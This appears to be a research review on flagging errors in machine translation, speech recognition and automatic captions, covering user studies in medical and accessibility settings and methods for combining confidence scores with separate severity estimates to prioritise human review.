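The top label went to 8 of the 11 translations with insignificant risk, 4 of the 8 with mild risk, and 2 of the 9 with moderate or worse risk. The scores therefore tended to fall as risk rose, but two dangerous translations still got the top label.

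These proportions are very uncertain because they come from so few sentences. If the labels were unrelated to risk, a gap at least as large as that between 8 of 11 and 2 of 9 would occur about 7% of the time. The true share of dangerous translations that get the top label could be from about 3% to 60%.

The table also mixes correct and incorrect translations. The bilingual physicians considered 15 of the 28 adequate, and most of these were probably in the low-risk columns. A score that detected errors but was unrelated to their severity could therefore produce much the same pattern. Leaving out the translations with insignificant risk reduces this problem, but at least four of the remaining 17 must have been adequate, because the physicians considered only 13 inadequate.

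Among those 17, the labels rank moderate-or-worse translations below mild ones with an AUROC of 0.60. If labels and risk were unrelated, 95% of samples this small would give a value between about 0.24 and 0.76. The study therefore can't show whether severe errors score lower than mild ones.

Dangerous translations were easier to separate from translations with insignificant risk than mildly risky ones were, with AUROCs of 0.78 and 0.65 respectively. The raw scores would allow a finer comparison, because the middle label covered only scores from 0.072 to 0.101 on a scale from −1 to 1.

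Mehandru and colleagues chose many sentences because they were likely to be mistranslated. In an earlier study that they cite, 8% of Google's Chinese translations risked clinically significant harm, while 32% of the translations in their own study had moderate or worse risk. If the labels worked equally well on the earlier sentences, using only translations with the top label would reduce the share that risked such harm from 8% to about 3%.

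### Better decisions, but more dangerous errors

The main measure of the physicians' decisions was confidence-weighted accuracy. The physicians rated their confidence in each decision from 1 to 5. Each decision scores a fifth of that rating, counted as positive if the decision is right and negative if it is wrong. The measure is the average of these scores, expressed as a percentage from −100% to 100%. For example, a physician who makes one right decision with a confidence of 5 and one wrong decision with a confidence of 3 scores (1 − 0.6)/2, or 20%.

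Quality labels raised the average from 11.2 to 19.6, while back-translation raised it only from 7.9 to 8.6. The physicians always judged the sentences without help first, so practice could explain some of the improvement with labels. But the back-translation group had the same practice and barely improved.

Back-translation was much better at exposing harmful errors. The table shows the percentage of physicians who made the right decision about six of the riskier translations.

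| Subject of the sentence | Risk | Back-translation | Quality label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epilepsy diagnosis and drugs to take | Life-threatening | 97 | 80 |
| Doses of two antibiotics | High | 94 | 53 |
| Draining of a knee | High | 91 | 37 |
| Drinking enough fluids | Moderate | 89 | 40 |
| Cause of a fainting episode | Moderate | 80 | 23 |
| No alcohol or driving with a painkiller | Moderate | 71 | 43 |

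Both high-risk translations had the middle label, which meant that the translation retained most of the meaning. That could be true of an antibiotic instruction with the wrong dose. The label doesn't show which part of the meaning is missing, so physicians can't use their medical knowledge to judge the consequences. A back-translation shows the content, so they can see whether the problem is in the dose or the grammar.

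Some of back-translation's advantage may come from making physicians more cautious in general. The translation back into English can add mistakes or sound odd even when the Chinese is fine. In one example, a sentence about fainting after IV placement came back as "you lose consciousness after the vein injection". Physicians with quality labels did better on adequate translations, which suggests that back-translation led the others to withhold more good ones.

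Which aid is better depends on how bad each mistake is, and confidence-weighted accuracy counts using a dangerous translation and withholding a good one as equally bad. Three translations carried high or life-threatening risk. A physician with labels would have used 1.30 of them on average, and a physician with back-translation would have used 0.18. Only 15 translations were adequate. Leaving aside the less dangerous errors, back-translation is therefore the better aid if using one of the three dangerous translations is at least 14 times as bad as withholding an adequate one, even if back-translation makes physicians withhold all 15.

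The physicians had more confidence in the quality labels, which they rated 2.6 out of 5, than in back-translation, which they rated 1.6. When asked what they would want from such a tool, they most often chose a simple verdict on whether the translation was correct, an explanation of where the errors were, and error categories relevant to medicine.

### Translators and highlighted words

Professional translators can fix errors as well as reject them, and highlighted words could show them where to look. *QE4PE* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 42 professionals. Twenty-four of them edited machine translations of medical abstracts and social media posts from English into Italian or Dutch. The others produced one set of highlights or judged the results.

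The 24 editors worked in four groups of six, each with three people per language. The first group saw no highlights. The second saw highlights on words that at least two of three earlier translators had changed. The third saw highlights where the translation system's probabilities varied most under dropout, and the fourth saw highlights on errors predicted by XCOMET, a trained quality-estimation model.

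The researchers also planted 13 errors they classed as critical, such as wrong numbers and reversed meanings. The uncertainty method highlighted all of them in both languages, human consensus highlighted 65%, and XCOMET 62%. The table shows how often the editors fixed some of these errors, as a percentage.

| Planted error | No highlights | Human consensus | Uncertainty | XCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
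| Title translated literally | 83 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Wrong number | 67 | 83 | 83 | 83 |
| Two numbers swapped | 17 | 50 | 33 | 67 |
| Negation removed | 50 | 33 | 33 | 50 |
| All 13 errors | 44 | 63 | 60 | 60 |

All three kinds of highlight seem to have helped, but the most complete one helped no more than the others. Even when every planted error was highlighted, editors left 40% of the errors in the text. One likely reason is that the uncertainty method highlighted 16% of the Italian text and 20% of the Dutch, and editors left at least three-quarters of the highlighted text unchanged. The highlights also looked much the same on a reversed result as on an acceptable phrase.

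The removed negation is the clearest case of a short, harmful error. It turned a medical finding of no significant differences into one of significant differences, and editors fixed it no more often with highlights than without. The uncertainty method and XCOMET both highlighted the error in both languages, but a highlight can only mark the words that remain, and "significant differences" looks normal. Editors were much better at fixing the title of *The Last of Us*, a mistake unlikely to harm anyone.

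With six editors in each group, one person's decision changes the figure for a single error by about 17 percentage points. Some of the overall gain may also come from differences between the editors. For example, the human-consensus highlights missed one wrong acronym in both languages, yet editors in that group fixed it 58% of the time, while editors without highlights never did. The editors with highlights may have been more thorough, or they may have noticed the error because another wrong acronym in the same sentence was highlighted in Dutch.

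Most editors said that the highlights didn't influence their work or help them find errors they would otherwise have missed. One called the highlights "more of an eye distraction". The results for planted errors suggest that the editors underestimated the benefit, so asking users is not a reliable way to find out whether a score helps.

### Captions for blind readers

Warnings about possible errors matter more to blind readers, who can't check a caption against the picture. For *Understanding Blind People's Experiences with Computer-Generated Captions of Social Media Images* (2017), MacLeod, Bennett and colleagues first observed six blind Twitter users. They told the participants that software had written the captions and that some would be wrong.

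The participants still tended to believe captions that didn't fit. In one tweet, Hillary Clinton rejected the idea that "our best days are behind us". The picture showed her walking onto a stage, but the low-confidence caption described a man doing a skateboard trick. One woman explained the mismatch by imagining an older man on the skateboard. She said she would probably have shared the tweet, and that its political message would have annoyed her friends.

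The researchers then asked 100 blind and visually impaired people to rate ten captions. The wording stressed the chance of being right for some participants, such as "There's an 80% chance", and the chance of error for others, such as "There's a 20% chance I'm wrong". Some participants got these warnings as numbers and others in words.

When a caption didn't fit the tweet, people who saw the warnings about error trusted the caption less (1.8 against 2.0 on a three-point scale) and found it less helpful for understanding the image (3.4 against 3.8 on a five-point scale). Whether the warning used numbers or words made no significant difference. These effects are small, and the statistical tests seem to have treated several ratings from the same person as independent, which makes the results look more certain than they are.

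The level of confidence made even less difference. Captions with a reported confidence of 94–99% had an average trust rating of 2.0, while those with 5–25% had 1.96. Readers seem to have relied mainly on whether a caption fitted the tweet.

That strategy fails when a wrong caption is plausible. A tweet about wildlife photographs included a picture of two otters, and the software described the picture as a bear swimming. For captions that fitted the tweet, including this one, wording that stressed the chance of error raised the average helpfulness rating from 3.8 to 4.0.

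The wording also can't correct a bad score. The software labeled an alligator on a golf course as a horse with 98% confidence. Depending on the wording, a reader would see a 98% chance that the label was right or a 2% chance that it was wrong, and neither is much of a warning. MacLeod and colleagues measured trust and helpfulness but didn't grade the captions' errors by severity, so the results can't show whether cautious wording prevents the more harmful mistakes.

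### Marked captions and slowed speech

Deaf readers of live captions have to read the words while watching the speaker. In *Deaf and Hard-of-Hearing Perspectives on Imperfect Automatic Speech Recognition*, Berke, Caulfield and Huenerfauth (2017) first had 21 deaf and hard-of-hearing people compare twelve ways of showing a recogniser's confidence. The researchers then showed 107 people simulated business meetings with captions that had a word error rate of about 23%. Words with low confidence scores were plain, italicised, underlined, or yellow and bold.

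Participants liked the idea of seeing the recogniser's confidence, but after trying it, 86% ranked the plain captions first. Their most common complaint was that the markings were distracting. They also thought the marked captions were less accurate, although the error rates were the same. That added doubt could be useful if they had trusted the plain captions too much, since nearly a quarter of the words were wrong. But the study measured preferences, not whether readers understood the meeting or noticed serious errors.

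Kuhn and colleagues review earlier studies, which had mixed results. Highlighting the words that were probably correct improved comprehension in one study of deaf readers, but another experiment found no significant benefit from coloured text.

Software can also convey confidence by sound. Nowrin and Vertanen (2025), in *Using Confidence Scores to Improve Eyes-free Detection of Speech Recognition Errors*, had 48 sighted people dictate sentences, listen to a synthetic voice read back the recogniser's transcript, and say whether it contained an error. People were right 85% of the time when the voice slowed down only for sentences with a confidence below 0.93, compared with 80% at normal speed, 76% when every sentence was slow, and 79% when a beep came before uncertain sentences.

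Only the difference between 85% and 76% was statistically significant, so the experiment doesn't establish that selective slowing is better than normal speed. But selective slowing added only about a third of a second per sentence.

Participants located 62% of missing words but only 2% of added ones. They had just dictated the sentence, which probably made it easier to notice that a word was missing. Someone relying on captions to follow another speaker doesn't have that advantage. Blind users may not do much better than these sighted participants. Nowrin and Vertanen cite an experiment in which blind people identified 42% of recognition errors by ear and sighted people identified 38%, which was not a significant difference.

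### Do unmarked errors get less attention?

Highlighting can do harm if people stop checking the words without highlights. Kuhn and colleagues tested nine recognisers and found that confidence scores missed about half of all errors. They also ran an experiment with 36 German speakers, who each corrected three Whisper transcripts while the audio played once, with no replay. One transcript had no highlights, one had highlights on about 4% of words, and one used a threshold of 0.99, which highlighted 13–21% of words.

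The participants reduced the word error rate by 47% without highlights, 48% with a few highlights and 45% with many. These differences were not significant. The experiment makes a large overall benefit unlikely, but it can't rule out a small one. With highlights, the participants could also have fixed more of the serious errors and fewer of the trivial ones without changing the word error rate.

When there were fewer highlights, the odds that participants changed an error were 2.64 times as high if it was highlighted. When there were many, the odds did not differ significantly, and participants found the highlights less useful. Seven of the 16 people who commented on the highlights said they had started to ignore them.

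The higher odds don't prove that highlighting drew attention away from other errors. A badly garbled word may get a low confidence score and also be easy to notice without a highlight. Each transcript appeared in all three versions, so the researchers could test this by comparing how often people fixed the same error with and without a highlight, but they don't report that comparison.

*On the Benefits of Confidence Visualization in Speech Recognition* (Vertanen and Kristensson, 2008) describes an experiment in which sixteen people dictated short paragraphs and clicked on any errors in the result. In half of the trials, the software underlined uncertain words in red, using a stronger colour for lower confidence. The researchers compared errors with similar confidence scores between trials with underlining and trials without it.

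| Errors | Found without underlining | Found with underlining |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence of 0.9 or less, visibly underlined | 81% | 92% |
| Confidence above 0.9, not visibly underlined | 82% | 71% |
| All errors | 81% | 84% |

People found significantly more of the low-confidence errors when the software underlined them. They found fewer of the high-confidence errors, which had no visible underlining in either condition. This second difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.085), but it was as large as the first and would explain why underlining had little effect overall. People probably relied on the underlining and checked the other words less carefully, although a study of 16 people is too small to confirm this.

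The software could also underline a gap where a word might be missing, because the recogniser estimated the chance that the speaker had said nothing at each point in the sentence. Without marked gaps, a reader who trusts the underlining may be especially likely to miss a dropped "not".

The translators' edits give conflicting evidence about whether highlights make people check the rest of the text less carefully. The figures from Sarti and colleagues imply that Dutch translators with highlights changed 6–8% of the text outside them, while those who worked without highlights changed 11–12% of the same text. The two groups changed similar amounts of the highlighted text. This pattern is consistent with less careful checking outside the highlights. But Italian translators with highlights changed 8–14% of the text outside them, compared with 3–4% for those without. Each group had only three translators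 per language, and many of their edits were probably matters of taste, so neither result is strong evidence about missed errors.

If people do neglect unmarked words, the effect of underlining on harm depends on whether severe errors get low confidence scores. Suppose the detection rates from Vertanen and Kristensson apply equally to severe and mild errors, and the software underlines 70% of mild errors but only 30% of severe ones. Underlining would then raise the share of mild errors that people find from 81% to 86%, but lower the share of severe errors they find from 82% to 77%. If one error in twenty were severe, the share of all errors found would rise from 81% to 85%, and researchers who counted all errors equally would conclude that underlining helped.

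None of these experiments can test that prediction. Mehandru and colleagues graded harm, but every sentence in the second round had an aid, so there were no unmarked errors. Sarti and colleagues planted errors they considered critical, but no matching set of minor ones. Kuhn and colleagues used three transcripts that probably contained only about 80 errors in total, and if one in twenty were severe, there would be four severe errors. A better experiment would plant equal numbers of severe and mild errors and highlight a random half of each, so that the effect of a highlight couldn't be confused with how obvious the error was.

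## Estimating severity separately from confidence

If confidence scores don't reliably fall as errors get worse, a system can estimate severity separately and multiply it by the chance of error. The confidence score then only has to be an accurate probability. The severity estimate can come from a fixed list of severity ratings for different kinds of word, a trained classifier or a language model.

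Suppose a recogniser writes "He takes, um, 15 mg twice a day" in a patient's notes. A wrong dose or frequency carries a penalty of 25, any other wrong word carries a penalty of 1, and having someone check a word carries a penalty of 0.5.

| Word | Confidence | Cost if wrong | Expected harm | Send for review? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| um | 0.60 | 1 | 0.40 | no |
| takes | 0.90 | 1 | 0.10 | no |
| 15 | 0.97 | 25 | 0.75 | yes |
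| twice | 0.99 | 25 | 0.25 | no |

Only the dose is worth checking, but any confidence threshold high enough to flag it would also flag "um" and "takes".

Whether to check the dose depends on both estimates. If words that score 0.97 are actually right 99% of the time, the expected harm is 0.25, which is too low to justify a check. A check is also unjustified if those words are right 97% of the time but a wrong dose has a severity of 10 instead of 25, since the expected harm is then 0.30.

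### Clinicians' labels and an automatic judge

Ellis and colleagues collected clinicians' labels, which provide severity estimates for real transcription errors in 298 utterances. The utterances came from 21 calls with cataract patients after surgery and 21 mock consultations with general practitioners. Every utterance contained a transcription difference, so the labels are suited to comparing severe errors with mild ones.

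Kappa, on which the two clinicians scored 0.54 before they reconciled their labels, corrects for chance agreement:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ).

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, and pₑ is the agreement expected if both people assigned labels at random in their usual proportions. The clinicians agreed on 79% of utterances, and their kappa implies that they would have agreed on about 54% by chance. Chance agreement was this high because most errors had no clinical impact.

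Standard measures of transcript quality matched the reconciled labels poorly. Ellis and colleagues tested 28 of them using Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that is 0 for no relationship and 1 for a perfect one. Word error rate had a tau of 0.21. The best measure, a small model that predicts whether two sentences imply each other, had a tau of 0.42, ignoring the sign because its scores fall as severity rises. All 28 measures scored the harmless change from a patient's "been feeling fine actually" to "it's sitting fine actually" as worse than the dangerous change from "not throat" to "not so".

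The researchers then built an automatic judge from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google language model from 2025. It reads the true transcript and the recogniser's version, explains the differences and assigns one of the three impact labels. To improve its instructions, they used a method in which a language model examines the judge's mistakes and proposes new prompts. They scored the judge's answers with this cost matrix, where higher is better:

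| Correct label | Judge picks no impact | Judge picks minimal | Judge picks significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| No impact | 1.2 | 0.3 | −1.0 |
| Minimal impact | 0.3 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Significant impact | −1.2 | 0.4 | 1.5 |

The matrix is meant to discourage the judge from missing dangerous errors, but it does so only mildly. Calling a significant error harmless scores 2.7 points less than the right answer, and calling a harmless error significant scores 2.2 points less, so the penalty for the first mistake is only about 1.2 times as large. A hospital might want a much larger ratio.

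On 50 test utterances, the judge matched the reconciled label 90% of the time, with a kappa of 0.816. The published scores imply that the reconciled labels were "no impact" for 31 utterances, "minimal impact" for 6 and "significant impact" for 13, while the judge assigned those labels 30, 7 and 13 times. Chance agreement would be (31 × 30 + 6 × 7 + 13 × 13)/50², or 0.456, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.456)/(1 − 0.456) = 0.816.

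The same scores imply that the judge found 11 of the 13 significant errors. In their original labels, one clinician also identified 11 and the other identified 8. This is a good result for the judge, but with only 13 cases, its true miss rate for significant errors could be anywhere from about 2% to 45%.

Ellis and colleagues used the recognisers' confidence scores only to help match the two transcripts. They didn't compare the scores with the clinicians' labels, so the study doesn't show whether severe errors got lower confidence. The labels for the mock consultations are public, so this would be fairly easy to test.

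The judge also needs the true transcript, so it can't flag errors in a live transcript. It can still help a hospital choose between recognisers or find out which kinds of error are dangerous.

One possible workaround is to treat each of the recogniser's alternatives, such as "50" for "15", as the truth in turn and have the judge label the resulting error. The labels would give the severity of each error, and the recogniser would give its probability. Ellis and colleagues didn't try this, and it wouldn't help if the true words weren't among the alternatives.

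### Failed voice commands

*Significant ASR Error Detection for Conversational Voice Assistants* (Harvill, Khaziev and colleagues) describes a similar detector for Amazon's Alexa. An error counted as significant if annotators thought it was extremely likely to make the assistant fail. Getting a song title wrong was significant, but transcribing "turn all kitchen lights off" as "turn off kitchen lights off" wasn't, because the assistant could still interpret the command correctly.

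The detector compares the recogniser's transcript with a reference transcript. Its developers had human labels for only 746 sessions, so they produced thousands more automatically:

1. They measured the difference in meaning between the two transcripts with a sentence-embedding model, which represents each sentence as a list of numbers.
2. They labelled very small differences insignificant and large ones significant, and left out the uncertain cases in between.
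3. They trained a language model with 7 billion parameters on these labels, then trained it further on the human ones.

In cross-validation, which also included 300 sessions with identical transcripts, the detector found 80% of significant errors, and 85% of the errors it flagged were significant. A classifier that used only word error rate found 93% of significant errors, but only 51% of its flags were correct.

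Errors that involved small changes in wording were harder to detect. The embedding model measured almost no difference in meaning in 138 sessions, but annotators found significant errors in 17 of them. The trained detector identified 8 of those 17, and the embedding model alone identified none. This is a concern for medical transcripts, where one wrong number can matter a great deal.

Harvill and colleagues suggest that the reference transcript could come from a larger, more accurate recogniser instead of a person. A company could then check recordings afterwards without paying for human transcription, but the detector would miss any error that both recognisers made. Another limitation is that the detector measures whether a command would fail, which is often just an inconvenience.

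### Building severity into the recogniser

Severity can also influence how a speech recogniser learns. *Evaluating and Improving Automatic Speech Recognition using Severity* (Whetten and Kennington, 2023) proposes two automatic measures of how bad a transcription error is, one using sentiment analysis and the other using text embeddings. In tests of five recognisers on simulated conversations between patients and doctors, the measures captured features of errors that word error rate missed.

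They then trained a recogniser that took severity into account, and concluded that the approach had potential. Measuring the severity of a mistake requires knowing what the speaker said, but the trained recogniser can transcribe new speech without a reference transcript. The main weakness is that sentiment and similarity in meaning are only rough substitutes for harm. For example, changing "15 mg" to "50 mg" would probably have little effect on a sentence's sentiment.

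Severity-aware training could also change what a confidence score means. In a simple version, training gives more weight to examples where a mistake would be worse. Suppose the speaker said "isn't" in 90% of a set of unclear recordings and "is" in the other 10%, and training counts each "is" recording 25 times because missing an "is" is dangerous. Under the usual training objective, the best probability for "is" is then (0.10 × 25)/(0.10 × 25 + 0.90), or 0.74.

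That score reflects severity, but it is no longer the probability that the word is right, so multiplying the remaining 0.26 by the severity of an error would not give the expected harm. A developer who wants to combine probability and severity later would do better to leave severity out of the recogniser's training or recalibrate its scores afterwards.

### Classifiers for critical translation errors

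Translation classifiers can work without a reference translation because they compare the translation with the original text. Much of the recent work on English–German translation uses the dataset from *SynCED-EnDe 2025* (Chopra, Sparrenberg and Sifa, 2025). Chopra and colleagues translated sentences from online forums and British government guidance with the commercial system DeepL, then had GPT-4o insert errors into half of them. The errors changed names, numbers, negations or safety information, or added abusive language.

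GPT-4o also rated the severity of each case in the 1,000-sentence evaluation set from 1 to 5. The dataset's risk score is 0.6S + 0.4A, where S is severity and A is how far the meaning has moved from the original, also on a five-point scale. An error's severity had little relationship to how obvious it was, so reviewers can't assume the most serious errors will be easy to see. However, these ratings come from a language model that was instructed to use the middle of the scale for most cases.

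*Towards Reliable Machine Translation* (Chopra, Sparrenberg and Sifa, 2026) and *How Small Can You Go?* (Chopra, Sparrenberg and colleagues, 2025) tested classifiers on this dataset and two older ones. The table shows the Matthews correlation between the classifiers' yes-or-no predictions and the correct labels, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect agreement. The researchers gave GPT-4o only instructions but trained the other models on labelled examples.

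| Classifier | WMT21, real errors | WMT22, planted errors | SynCED-EnDe, planted errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.33 | 0.55 | 0.95 |
| XLM-R-large | 0.46 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.51 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Qwen-3-1.7B | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.88 |

The trained GPT-4o-mini was almost perfect on planted errors but much worse on the WMT21 data, where three people had judged real translations of Wikipedia comments. The published figures imply it found about 195 of 300 critical errors and wrongly flagged about 105 of 700 acceptable translations. It was only slightly better than XLM-R-large, an older and much smaller model. All four models are now old, and current ones may do better, but high scores on planted errors would not be good evidence that they do.

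Qwen-3-1.7B is small enough to run on a laptop, which would let hospitals and law firms check confidential text without sending it to another company. The smallest models in that study, with 350 million and 600 million parameters, mostly missed errors in numbers and names, which are among the errors a screening tool most needs to catch.

None of these classifiers estimates how severe an error is. They label translations as either critical or acceptable, so an added insult and a wrong dose get the same label. They also don't provide a tested probability for calculating expected harm, and the 2026 study leaves better confidence calibration to future work. Splitting the missed errors in SynCED-EnDe by severity rating would at least show whether the classifiers miss the worst errors more or less often than the others.

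### Planning for a bad outcome

A single estimate of quality or harm doesn't show how wrong it might be. In *Exploring Prediction Uncertainty in Machine Translation Quality Estimation*, Beck, Specia and Cohn (2016) instead predicted a probability distribution for the time a translator would need to correct each sentence. Their models used 17 simple features and needed no reference translation.

They give the example of a project manager whose translators have little experience of correcting machine output. Giving them a bad translation is worse than discarding a usable one, so underestimating the correction time should count for more than overestimating it. If y is the true time and ŷ is the estimate, the loss is

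w(y − ŷ) if the estimate is too low, and ŷ − y if it is too high.

The formula printed in the paper swaps these two cases, but the version here matches the paper's explanation and its results for the best estimate.

Raising the estimate slightly reduces the loss by w per unit if the true time is higher and increases it by 1 per unit if the true time is lower. These effects balance when the probability that the true time is below the estimate equals w/(w + 1). With w = 3, this is 0.75, so the best estimate is the 75th percentile of the distribution.

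Suppose two translations both have a median predicted correction time of 2 seconds per word, but their 75th percentiles are 2.4 and 5 seconds. A manager with a limit of 3 seconds would accept both based on the median, but only the first based on the 75th percentile.

The manager can change w without retraining the model, because the distribution stays the same. One model could therefore serve both a cautious hospital and a company that wants to publish as many product reviews as possible.

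Beck and colleagues tested this on three language pairs, with 858 to 2,828 sentences each. With w = 3, their most flexible model had a 2–6% lower loss than a standard model that could predict negative times. Both models used the 75th percentile, so the comparison doesn't show how much better that is than using the median.

Another test used a loss that grows exponentially when the correction time is underestimated, but the results were inconclusive. The flexible models did worse than the standard one on this loss, probably because their distributions were too narrow to allow for very long correction times. Using the method to estimate the severity of dangerous errors could run into the same problem, because harm can also rise steeply.

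Correction time doesn't measure harm, since a reversed safety warning takes seconds to fix while a clumsy but harmless paragraph can take minutes. The same method could predict harm grades instead of correction times, and the average of the predicted distribution would then be the expected harm.

### When the severity estimate is wrong

A severity model can be wrong with as much confidence as a recogniser. Ellis and colleagues gave their final prompt to ten other language models, and kappa ranged from 0.14 to 0.65. They had tuned the prompt for Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the comparison was unfair to the other models, but it shows that replacing the model could make a severity judge much less reliable.

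If the same language model estimates both probability and severity, its mistakes in the two estimates may be related. A model that misunderstands a contract term will probably also misjudge the consequences of misreading it. Using separate models would reduce this risk, although models with similar training data can still share mistakes.

Developers can also allow for the judge's known error rate. In the test by Ellis and colleagues, the judge gave the label "no impact" 30 times and was wrong once. If that case was a significant error with a severity score of 25, the average severity behind a "no impact" label would be 25/30, or 0.83, rather than 0. A single case gives a very rough estimate, but the principle is the same as calibrating a confidence score. A hospital could also set a minimum severity score for doses, allergies and negations, regardless of the judge's label. Detectors that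 read a model's internal activity, like the ones that find hallucinations in Whisper, could improve the estimated probability of error but would not replace the severity estimate.

Severity labels may also be wrong for a new setting. Both clinicians who labelled the transcripts were ophthalmologists, even though more than half the utterances came from general practice. The judge's final instructions list changing "once a day" to "twice a day" as an error with minor impact. That rating may be reasonable for some eye drops, but the same change could be dangerous for a blood thinner. Similarly, Harvill and colleagues count confusion between singular and plural nouns as insignificant, although "take the tablets" and "take the tablet" are different instructions.

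The translation results point to the same problem. WMT, the annual evaluation campaign that produced the two older datasets, warns that the texts and annotations in its 2022 task differ from those in its 2021 task. Chopra and colleagues trained GPT-4o-mini on all three datasets together, but about 91% of the examples came from WMT22. The model may therefore have learned to identify critical errors as they are labeled in WMT22, which would help explain its much lower score on WMT21.

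Estimating probability and severity separately makes this easier to fix, because a hospital that moves a system from eye care to cardiology can replace the severity estimates and keep the recogniser. It would still have to check that the confidence scores are calibrated for the new recordings. The new severity estimates might not need many labels. Ellis and colleagues used 218 labelled utterances to tune their judge and 30 more to choose between prompts, and Harvill and colleagues needed only a few hundred human labels in addition to automatic ones. A test that could rule out a high rate of missed severe errors would need many more.

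### Too many flags

Flagging every risky term would give reviewers far too much to check, and people tend to ignore highlights when there are too many. Suppose a set of transcripts contains 500 doses, drug names and negations. If the harm from an uncaught error in any of them is rated 25 and the effort of a check is rated 0.5 on the same scale, a reviewer should check only the terms with a confidence below 0.98. If 400 terms score above that, the reviewer has 100 to check. If the 400 unchecked terms have an average confidence of 0.99, the hospital should expect about four uncaught errors, or more if the recogniser is overconfident.

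A classifier alone can produce too many false flags because most translations are acceptable. On the WMT21 data, GPT-4o-mini found about 65% of critical errors and wrongly flagged about 15% of acceptable translations. At those rates, if 200 of 10,000 sentences had critical errors, it would flag 130 of those and 1,470 acceptable sentences, so only about 8% of its flags would be correct.

A ranking lets reviewers begin with the riskiest outputs and stop when they run out of time. Metzger (2026) tested this in *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* on 15,493 passages translated by three language models from Pali, an ancient language of Buddhist scripture. A panel of stronger models scored the translations without a reference. Checking the riskiest 10% would have caught 81.6% of the major errors, compared with 10% for a random selection.

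For that figure, language models also decided which errors were major, so mistakes they share with the scoring panel could make the result look better than it is. When Metzger compared five reference-free signals with human judgements, the scores still did best. Two of the other four, disagreement between the translators and translating the English back into Pali, added only secondary information.

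Ranking by expected harm would put a likely error in a greeting below a less likely error in a dose. It also offers a way to set the minimum expected harm that justifies a check when the number of reviewers is fixed. If they can check 100 items a day, that minimum is effectively the expected harm of the hundredth item, because checking anything lower on the list would mean skipping an item with higher expected harm.
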